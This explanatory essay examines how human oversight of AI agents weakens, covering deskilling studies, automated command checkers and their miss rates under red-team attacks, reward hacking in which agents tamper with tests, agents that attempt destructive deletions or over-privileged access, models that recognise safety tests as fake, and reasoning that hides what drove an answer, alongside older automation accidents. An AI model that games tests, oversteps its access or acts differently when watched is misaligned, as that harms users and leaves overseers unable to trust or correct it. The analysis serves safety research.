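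The study has serious limits. It compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may explain the fall in detection rates. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have spent less time on each inspection, but the study had no data on inspection times. The fall was also largest at the centres that had started with the highest detection rates, which might have dropped back towards the average anyway. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed.

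Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may have lost attention rather than skill. They were still doing almost half of their examinations unaided, and people with decades of experience seem unlikely to forget how to spot an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. Such a lapse in attention might disappear faster than a real loss of ability.

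The study drew several letters. In one with the same title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors might be reallocating their skills. When software reliably finds growths, a doctor may spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or misleading. The original researchers replied that their study was meant to generate a hypothesis, and that trials still had to establish whether the effect was real.

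A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such effect. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

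| Doctors | Unaided, before AI | With AI | Unaided, after AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while the AI was helping them. They seem to have kept part of this gain afterwards, but that part disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors, some of whom did very few examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed.

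This evidence is stronger than the Polish comparison in some ways, because Pedersen and colleagues planned the phases in advance and followed the same doctors for longer. But they also had no comparison group that never used AI. The AI didn't measurably help the experienced doctors, so they may never have come to depend on it. Their odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12, so the study can't rule out a modest decline.

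Skill loss in colonoscopy is possible but unproven, and other assessments of the evidence also differ. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study and treats it as an early signal. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, regards long-term data from another group as reassuring.

The effect might be larger in software development. The doctors in both studies still held the camera and looked at every image themselves, while a programmer whose agent writes all the code gives up far more practice. This is an extrapolation, and testing it would require a study of programmers.

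### How a more reliable system can let more errors through

The number of errors that get past a human check is

errors missed = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

where *N* is the number of decisions, *e* is the system's error rate and *c* is the share of errors that people catch. In the example below, the numbers of decisions and the error rates are invented. The catch rates come from Anthropic's experiment, on the assumption that people would catch ordinary errors as often as the planted commands.

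| | Early system | Improved system |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions (assumed) | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Error rate (assumed) | 1% | 0.1% |
| Errors made | 10 | 20 |
| Share caught | 17% | 5% |
| Errors missed | 8.3 | 19 |

The improved system is ten times more reliable, but more than twice as many errors get through. Most of the increase comes from heavier use, since 16.6 errors would have got through even if people had continued to catch 17% of them. Even with the weaker checking, the improved system would let through fewer errors than the early one if it made fewer than about 8,700 decisions.

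Whether 19 missed errors is worse depends on who would otherwise have made the other 19,000 decisions. The improved system lets through almost nine times fewer errors per decision. If tired employees used to make those decisions and got 1% of them wrong, the company is much better off. But the errors are additional if the agent has created new work, such as changing thousands of prices every hour.

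The harm from weaker oversight also depends on how good the oversight was at the start. The programmer caught only 17% of the early system's errors, so losing most of that check adds only 2.4 errors. If she had caught 90%, just one error would have got through, and the rise to 19 would be mostly due to her declining attention. Teams with good oversight therefore have the most to lose. They may not notice the loss, because the number of errors they find falls whether the system is improving or they are looking less carefully. The programmer in the table found 1.7 errors with the early system and finds one with the improved system, and she could mistake that drop for progress.

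### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues combine these effects into a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer." To supervise an agent, a person needs attention, an up-to-date understanding of its work, critical judgement and knowledge of the field. They argue that long use of agents wears down all of these. The user also has to decide whether each step is safe while wanting the task finished.

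Oversight may also weaken through a feedback loop. Developers often use people's ratings to train language models and may treat users' approval as a measure of an agent's success. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training on those approvals could favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are easier to approve but harder to check. This could happen without any developer intending it, if approval became the target while fewer people examined what they were approving.

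*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper. It reports no new experiments, and much of the research it reviews doesn't involve agents. For example, it cites early evidence that people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker connectivity between brain regions. This may only mean that they were doing less of the work at the time, and it doesn't show that they became worse at writing or judging essays. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it only as a possibility.

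Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to assess, while an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to authorise as it goes along. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. This is a fair point, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. Experienced users of Claude Code, for example, interrupt it more often than beginners do, though often for reasons unrelated to safety.

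"Oversight degrades the overseer" also combines short-term and long-term effects. A programmer who has stopped reading requests by mid-afternoon may be alert again the next morning, but rest won't restore her understanding of the code if she lost it by not writing any for a year. The evidence is stronger for decline over a long session, which the experiment with 1,053 testers concerns, than for decline over a career, which the colonoscopy studies don't settle.

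### Should machines do the checking?

If people are bad at watching for rare errors, the obvious answer is to automate that job too. Bainbridge accepted this for unlikely events that need quick attention, and recommended "even alarms on alarms" where necessary. Mitchell and colleagues also want automated checks, but only alongside human judgement.

In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check did much better than people. If it caught 89% of the improved system's 20 errors, only 2.2 would get through, compared with 19 under the tired programmer. The check has also stopped mistakes in Anthropic's own work. Claude once tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, which are groups of running programs, and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Another time, when asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to use a role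 with full administrative control. A person on her sixtieth approval of the day could easily have approved either action.

However, a comparison also requires knowing how often the check and the testers rejected harmless commands, because a check that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones but make the agent useless. Anthropic's account of the experiment doesn't include those rates.

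A greater worry is that the checker may be as poorly understood as the agent. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the checker by inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then improved it, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The attacks were designed to find weak points, so the 7% miss rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. But the new misses show that a change can improve a checker overall while making it worse in some cases, which its developers may discover only by testing.

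The check may also make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. Anthropic develops both Claude and the check, and models with similar training may misread a situation in the same way. The experiment doesn't show whether this happens, because the planted commands weren't Claude's own mistakes. Suppose the shop's agent tries to delete several storage volumes because they look unused. The check might block the deletion because it is irreversible. But if the check relies on the same misleading information as the agent, it might classify the deletion as a routine clean-up within the shop's own systems and allow it.

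According to Anthropic's figures, the check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of them. If the two sets of misses had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16, so some commands were apparently hard for both to recognise. Adding one of these testers after the check would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943, so a distracted person adds almost nothing as a second safeguard. A careful reviewer with a stake in the outcome might add much more.

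Adding a second check can also weaken the first. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment on breast X-rays in which physicians detected fewer cancers when they expected AI support. The programmer may likewise review code less carefully once she knows that a machine will check it too.

The evidence still suggests that the automated check is better than a tired person at catching clearly dangerous commands in a long session. But Anthropic's check looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, and many harmful errors fit none of these descriptions. For example, an agent with permission to change prices could give every customer the wrong discount, and only someone who knew the right discount would notice.

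A team that relies on a check to block an AI agent's dangerous actions also has to supervise the check, which raises Bainbridge's question again of who notices when the alarm fails. If the check blocks nothing all day, either the agent did nothing dangerous or the check missed something dangerous. The team can't tell which without an independent way to find out what the agent did and how the check classifies those actions.

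## Why can nobody say fully what these systems do?

Nobody can say fully what an AI agent does, because people didn't program most of its behaviour. Training produces the language model inside it, and the model's developers can't explain much of how it works. The software around the model may include code that no current employee has read, some of it written by AI. Other behaviour appears only when two systems interact, or after a supplier updates the model. Testing uncovers some of this behaviour, and research on the inner workings of models has begun to uncover more, but much of it is still not understood.

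### Behaviour learned in training

A programmer who writes a fraud check by hand decides which orders it will reject. To train a model instead, a developer chooses the data, a learning procedure and an objective for scoring the model. The procedure then adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the score is high. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people specify how models learn but not what the models learn. The weights don't contain a written rule that someone could look up.

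A model can learn to exploit a flaw in its objective. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program that had learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but they earn points by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers trained the program to earn points. It began by trying actions more or less at random, and training made it repeat whatever scored. It found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and learned to circle there and hit them. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished, yet it scored about 20% more than human players on average. The learning procedure had worked correctly, but the researchers had wrongly assumed that a program with a high score would also race well.

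Coding agents can go wrong in the same way if developers reward them for passing tests, since an agent can also pass a test by tampering with it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) lists faked tests and incomplete programs among the faults researchers are likely to miss if they don't know what their agents have produced.

A model can also rely on an accidental feature of its training data. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American hospitals. About 34% of the images from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. The network could identify an image's hospital almost perfectly, partly from details such as the metal markers that technicians place in the picture. It could use this as a shortcut, since ranking patients by hospital alone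 would have put a sick patient above a healthy one 86% of the time. The network ranked them correctly 93% of the time on new images from the same two hospitals, but only 82% of the time on images from a third.

Anyone watching the boat could see that something was wrong, but the X-ray network looked excellent as long as researchers tested it only at the hospitals that had supplied its training data.

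### Code that nobody has read

Unlike a model's weights, code is readable, but someone has to read it. Weizenbaum observed in 1972 that code often outlasts the people who understood it. Forgotten code in a live system contributed to the trading firm Knight Capital's losses in 2012. When AI agents write code, it can go into use without anyone ever having read it.

The extreme case is vibe coding, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's 2025 term for accepting AI-written code with little inspection. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 200 applications built this way, more than 90% of which had at least one security vulnerability. Software written by people has vulnerabilities too, so this figure alone doesn't show how much worse vibe coding is. But an owner who can't read the code has little chance of finding its vulnerabilities.

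Professional projects have more safeguards, though overall review rates can be misleading. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests on GitHub. About 61% had no recorded review, and their counts imply that a person reviewed only 16%. But in projects that also had pull requests by people, at least one person reviewed 30% of the AI-written ones and 31% of those written by people. Much of the shortfall in review therefore seems to depend on the project rather than on who wrote the code. The records also don't show whether a programmer read the agent's work before submitting it.

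About a quarter of human comments on pull requests with AI-written code in the shared projects were instructions to an agent, such as a command to fix an error, compared with under 2% on those with human-written code. Such a comment counts as human participation, but it doesn't show that anyone has evaluated the change.

Some projects have become more careful. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), 34% of projects with AI-written pull requests merged all of them without review in May 2025, but only 13% did by February 2026. Projects also seem to decide what to review based on risk, since they were much more likely to skip review for new tests than for bug fixes.

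Code that has been reviewed can still have received little scrutiny. Bodkin and colleagues studied open-source AI projects at 224 organisations and found that the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. Over the same period, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the early 2024 rate on code with signs of AI use, and to 46% on the rest. These figures are consistent with reviewers writing about as many comments as before on nearly three times as much code. They also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

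Even the people who produce code with AI understand it less well than code they write alone. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), 35 people wrote one short piece of code alone and another with a chatbot. The experimenters then planted errors in both, and in a third piece that the participants had never seen.

| Code | Planted errors found | Average time spent looking |
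|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with a chatbot | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

The chatbot saved about ten minutes of programming but afterwards added half a minute of work and led to some missed errors, which many teams would consider acceptable. But the participants searched code they had produced in the same session, and each piece was a single small function, so the experiment doesn't show what happens a year later in a program of 100,000 lines.

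The loss of understanding appears to grow when an agent writes the code. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, while others used a chatbot that gave only short generic snippets. The agent's users finished the game faster and more accurately but did much worse on questions about their own code. Among the agent's users, students who knew little about web programming submitted code as accurate as the more knowledgeable students' code but understood it less. A manager therefore can't conclude from working code that the person who submitted it could repair it.

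In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a developer describes giving a bug to an AI system, asking for a fix and rerunning the tests. The software keeps working, but the developer hasn't learned why it broke. Programmers have begun to call this lack of understanding "comprehension debt". Asking the AI to explain the code may help, but *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) reports a practitioner's concern that a plausible explanation may not produce lasting understanding.

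### Interactions and updates

Two systems can each follow a simple, well-understood rule and together do something that neither owner expected. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two sellers on Amazon offering a textbook about flies for more than a million dollars. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, presumably to be slightly cheaper. The other's set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Eisen suspected that the second seller didn't own the book and planned to buy it from the first if a customer ordered it. After each full round, both prices had risen by a factor of

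0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

At that rate, a price doubles about every three rounds, and a $50 book passes $23 million after 55 rounds. The more expensive copy peaked at $23,698,655.93 before somebody intervened. Either seller could have inspected every line of its own software without finding the problem, because the growth depended on the product of the two numbers. If the online shop lets its agent set prices, the shop faces the same difficulty with every competitor whose pricing rule it doesn't know.

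A supplier's update can change a system without any action by its owner. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same programming problems to the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code. A person would have copied the code from between the marks, but if a company fed the answers straight into another program, its product would have stopped working and its own records would not have shown why. Some suppliers let customers keep an old version for a while, which gives them time to test the new one but usually only postpones the change.

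### What understanding would mean

Rosenberg argued in her 1980 MIT thesis that whether a computer system is incomprehensible depends on who is trying to understand it and for what purpose. An airline's reservation system may be clear to the clerks who use it every day but baffling to the analysts who have to modify it.

For a team that has delegated decisions to an agent, understanding it would include being able to predict what it will do in new conditions, explain why it took a particular action, and identify where it is likely to fail. A team can have one of these abilities without the others. After the shop lost its backups, the programmer could explain from the log that the agent deleted the volumes because the disks were full, but she couldn't predict from that what else it might delete. Zech and colleagues could predict their network's accuracy at two hospitals, but not how far it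 would drop at a third.

Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors question AI researchers about their work and stop it if nobody understands it. The researchers couldn't use AI to answer, and would need a deep understanding of the design and the code. But they wouldn't have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, or know more about its internals than the rest of the industry does. Even this proposal has to make that exception, because almost nobody could pass otherwise.

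### Why testing doesn't close the gap

Suppose that 30 yes-or-no conditions can affect what the shop's agent does, such as whether a sale is on, whether the disks are full and whether the payment service is down. If the conditions are independent, there are

2^30 = 1,073,741,824

possible combinations. At one test a second, trying them all would take 34 years.

Testing works much better if failures depend on only a few conditions. Eight well-chosen tests can cover all four combinations of settings for every pair of the 30 conditions. But if a failure requires ten conditions to have specific settings, a random test has a 1 in 1,024 chance of triggering it, and 1,000 random tests would miss it 38% of the time. If it requires 20, they would miss it 99.9% of the time.

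The shop's accident happened because the access key permitted deletion, the disks were full, some volumes looked unused and nobody was watching. This combination wasn't rare, since random tests that varied the four conditions would have produced it about once in 16 attempts. But the team would still have missed the problem, because nobody knew the key permitted deletion and so nobody would have included that condition in the tests. Testers can vary only the conditions they think of, and obscure functionality often depends on a condition they haven't considered.

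A language model's output is usually partly random, so an agent built on one may pass a test once and fail it the next time. A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test, and someone who sees only its behaviour in the test can't tell whether this has happened.

### Looking inside the model

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by studying its internal workings. Researchers look for patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, then trace how these patterns combine to produce an answer. A model may contain information that it never uses, so researchers also change or remove a pattern to check whether the output changes.

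Barez and colleagues surveyed this field to find out whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They see promise in using this understanding to monitor and correct models, but say it is unclear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the most serious failures. They also warn that people may rely on a partial or incorrect explanation as though it were complete.

A paper that Anthropic published in July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gives a good idea of what the newest methods can do. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer its internal state is a long list of numbers, *h*. The researchers measured how small changes in this state affect the model's final internal state, at the same point in the text and at later points. They averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts to obtain a table of numbers,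 *J*, for each layer. They could then translate any internal state into words:

word probabilities = softmax(*W* × norm(*J* × *h*))

Here *norm* rescales the numbers, *W* is the part of the model that turns its final state into a score for each word or word fragment, and *softmax* converts the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the internal state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later.

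When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the list included "halfway" and "done", though neither word was in the request or the answer. In some safety tests, the list included "fake" and "fictional". Removing the corresponding patterns could reveal harmful behaviour. This is direct evidence that a good test result can depend on the model representing the situation as a test.

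The method can show that a concept was active and, when researchers intervene, that it influenced what the model did, but it can't rule out that something else was also going on. It works best for concepts that fit into a single word or word fragment, its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers, and most of the model's internal features lie outside the part it examines. A model can still write fluently and draw many inferences with that part suppressed. The method did reveal suspicious words such as "secretly" and "trick" in a model that tended to write malicious code, but the researchers already knew about that tendency, and it is harder to find a fault that nobody suspects.

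On the night the shop lost its backups, such a tool might have displayed "unused" as the agent chose which volumes to delete, which would help explain the deletion. But it wouldn't have shown the team months earlier what the agent would do when the disks filled up. It also couldn't have shown that the agent had permission to delete volumes, because that permission came from the access key, not the model.

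### A model's written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers advise against treating this as a reliable record of how a model reached its decision. In 2025 Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and looked at cases where a model had evidently used the hint to choose its answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of those cases. Newer models may do better or worse, but Anthropic's 2026 work on internal states also found reasoning that didn't appear in the model's output.

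Researchers from several laboratories, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argued in a joint 2025 paper that written reasoning is still worth monitoring, though it is an imperfect safeguard and changes in training could make it less informative. The shop's programmer therefore has good reason to stop the agent if its reasoning contains an alarming sentence, but reasoning that looks harmless is only weak evidence that an action is safe.

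### Trusting what nobody understands

Rosenberg linked incomprehensibility to trust because people who depend on a large system's output often must either do the computer's work themselves or accept the output uncritically. As the system becomes harder to trace and predict, checking it takes more work, so they accept more on trust. She thought this reliance easily turns into unjustified trust, especially when people are mistaken about what the system is for. Clearer programming methods would help only in part, because they make the program easier to understand but not the wider system of people, purposes and decisions around it.

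Her argument explains why people have to trust such systems, but it doesn't show that the systems are unreliable. People safely rely on many things they can't explain. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still disagree about exactly how the drugs cause unconsciousness. Moor's view that good performance can justify confidence in a computer fits this case well.

Relying on something without knowing how it works requires knowing when it does harm, as the history of thalidomide shows. Manufacturers sold the drug as a sedative from 1957, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, without adequate evidence that it was safe for the foetus. It caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, under strict rules on pregnancy testing and contraception.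 Scientists didn't identify the protein through which it causes the defects until 2010. In those 12 years, doctors could use the drug with much less danger because they knew not to give it to pregnant women, even though they didn't know how it caused the defects.

People can safely rely on a poorly understood drug only if several conditions hold. Researchers must compare it with an alternative in people like those who will take it. Every tablet must contain the same compound, and doctors must know which doses and patients the trials covered. Someone must collect reports of harm, and regulators must be able to withdraw the drug before most potential users have taken it.

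AI agents often fail to meet these conditions. A supplier can replace the model, and customers connect it to tools nobody tested it with. Harm may go unreported because nobody recognises it. Thousands of companies may also use the same model, so a fault can affect many of them before the first has worked out what happened.

Some uses come much closer to the drug case. A shop could keep one version of a model, use it only to sort customer emails into categories, and have a person check a random sample every week. The shop wouldn't need to know how the model works, since it would soon find out if the sorting got worse, and a misplaced email rarely does much damage. Gradual delegation makes these conditions harder to keep, because each step gives the agent a task that its record doesn't cover. Similarly, the evidence for thalidomide as a sedative didn't cover its use in pregnancy.

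## How did poorly understood functions cause accidents in older automation?

Conventional software and machinery caused accidents through poorly understood functions before anyone connected a language model to a live system. Official inquiries have reconstructed four cases: a trading firm's losses in 2012, two airliner crashes in 2018 and 2019, a stock market collapse in 2010, and an Australian welfare scheme that demanded money people didn't owe. Researchers disagree about whether better management can prevent such accidents or only make them rarer.

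### Are some accidents unavoidable?

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are unavoidable in some systems, no matter how careful the staff are. He started from the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape for more than two hours. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators thought this meant the valve had closed. It meant only that the valve had received a signal to close. A reading on another instrument led them to think the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling.

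Perrow blamed accidents on a combination of two properties. Complex interaction means that parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't readily see. Tight coupling means that parts are linked so directly that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people usually have time to work around a surprise. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact simply enough for engineers to prepare for most failures. A nuclear plant has both properties. Perrow called its accidents "normal" because they follow from its design, even if they are rare.

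Extra safeguards may not help much. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) explains that organisations often estimate the risk of disaster by multiplying the small failure probabilities of separate components. By this method, three safeguards that each fail one time in 100 seem to fail together one time in a million. But if all three need electricity and the power is out one time in 1,000, they fail together at least one time in 1,000.

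The rival view comes from research on high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous technology with very few accidents. In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants. They found that staff treated small irregularities as warnings, checked one another's work and investigated failures more to improve the system than to punish anyone. Much of what carrier crews knew was unwritten. One of the studies, quoted in Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), concluded that "the ship in operation is the only reliable manual". If that is right, an organisation that hands such work to a machine may lose knowledge it never wrote down.

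These researchers chose organisations with good records, so their work can't show that the practices caused the records. Careless organisations may have some of the same practices. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many near misses and thought Perrow's theory explained them better, though defenders of the rival theory could point out that none led to an accidental war.

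Kroll and colleagues argue that somebody usually knew about the danger before a disaster and the organisation failed to act, so they object to treating disasters as freak results of unforeseeable interactions. For example, engineers had repeatedly warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in the cold before it exploded in 1986.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, offers a third explanation. She treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works as specified. To keep a system safe, whoever controls it must know which states are dangerous, receive accurate information about its current state and be able to act in time. An investigator who looks only for a broken part may miss why nobody stopped the damage.

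Leveson and Clark Turner investigated the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, killing some of them. Its manufacturer had reused software from an earlier model but left out that model's independent hardware safety locks. The earlier model turned out to have one of the same software faults, but its locks had prevented overdoses. The online shop lost its backups in a similar way, because its programmer's approvals had been preventing a harm that nobody knew about.

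### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital, an American broker, handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. It had delegated part of this work to a program called SMARS, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The main account of what went wrong is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

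Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would keep sending orders if anything activated it.

Power Peg caused no accident for seven years. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace it and reused Power Peg's switch to turn on the new code. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the technician's work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

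On 1 August, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth server the switch turned on Power Peg. SMARS made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with billions of dollars in unwanted positions and lost over $460 million.

Some of Knight's staff knew that Power Peg existed, since they intended to delete it, but they didn't know that it was still on the eighth server or that it could no longer stop. Starting at 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent a group of employees 97 automated e-mails with the error message "Power Peg disabled". Staff could have learned of the problem from these e-mails, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them.

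After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position growing in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit and raised no automatic alarm. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones were coming from. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't pass that information to SMARS.

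Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its engineers looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. They removed the new code, a natural suspect, from the seven servers where it worked. This spread the fault from one server to all eight, because the old function was still on those seven servers too and customers' orders were still arriving with the switch set.

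The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the accident, which seems to favour the high-reliability view over Perrow's. But in his Kitchen Soap article, the engineer John Allspaw warns against treating the SEC's order as an accident investigation. The SEC's task was to establish which rules Knight had broken, and it didn't explain why Knight's engineers acted as they did, what else they had to attend to or what they did well. The missed step also looks more obvious to someone who knows it led to a $460 million loss.

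The SEC's criticism carries more weight because Knight had already had a comparable failure before it installed the new code. In October 2011, another Knight trading desk mistakenly used test data to produce live price quotes, which cost almost $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but didn't broadly review whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

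Boeing delegated part of the flying of the 737 MAX to software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). According to Fortune (2020), Boeing designed it to make the MAX feel the same to pilots as the previous generation of 737s. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

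Boeing and some officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the aircraft, knew about MCAS, but airline pilots didn't. AirInsight quotes a congressional finding that Boeing asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual within hours of getting approval in 2016 for a redesign that extended it to low speeds, and that the FAA agreed. Boeing also had a financial reason to avoid extra pilot training.

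Boeing had a warning about pilot response in 2012, when one of its own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to react to a mistaken activation of MCAS and concluded that the result could be catastrophic. According to Aviation Safety Network's summary of the Indonesian investigation, Boeing's assumptions about how crews would respond turned out to be wrong, and they had helped to justify relying on a single sensor.

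The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the fullest account of how the function entered service. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, so its judgements about Boeing's motives come from one political party, but it also sets out the sequence of events on the flights.

On 28 October 2018, a mechanic in Denpasar fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. Its readings were wrong by about 21 degrees. On the next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled against it. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit, recognised that the stabiliser was moving by itself and told them to cut its electrical power with two switches. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention using the switches.

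The following morning, a different crew took off in the same aircraft with the same fault. The control column shook and warnings showed that the speed and altitude readings disagreed, but none of these alerts identified MCAS. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew countered it for most of the flight but didn't cut the power to the stabiliser. The aircraft crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

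This pair of flights comes closest to a controlled comparison among the four cases. The aircraft and the fault were the same, but only the first crew had somebody who worked out what was happening. The first flight shows that the fault was survivable. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of knowledge, though, because he may have succeeded partly by not being busy flying.

Telling pilots about a function doesn't help enough if they have only minutes to apply an unfamiliar procedure. When an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people, Boeing had already told airlines about MCAS, and the FAA had ordered them to add instructions for a stabiliser that moves by itself. A sensor began giving false readings shortly after take-off, and MCAS activated four times. Flight data suggest that the crew cut power to the stabiliser, couldn't move it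 by hand and restored the power, after which MCAS activated again. The engines remained at their take-off setting, and SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* describes how opposing MCAS became increasingly difficult and finally impossible.

The Lion Air and Ethiopian crashes shared a design that let one false reading repeatedly push the plane's nose down. Boeing could have found that danger without predicting either accident. The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors for the Lion Air crash, and one investigator, quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*, said all nine had to occur together. That resembles Perrow's rare combination of small failures, but the Ethiopian crash happened without the refurbished sensor or the incomplete maintenance log.

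### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

In the Flash Crash, an American fund manager set out to sell about $4.1 billion of stock index futures (75,000 contracts whose value follows the stock market) to protect itself against falling share prices. It delegated the timing to a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. Nobody has found a hidden fault like Power Peg in the Flash Crash.

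A joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published that September, described how this rule interacted with other programs. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began reselling them, largely to one another. This raised trading volume, so the selling program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

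The program treated higher volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. Suppose, with invented numbers, that volume rises from 20,000 contracts a minute to 100,000 because the same contracts are changing hands five times as often. The program would then sell 9,000 a minute instead of 1,800, even though no new buyers had arrived.

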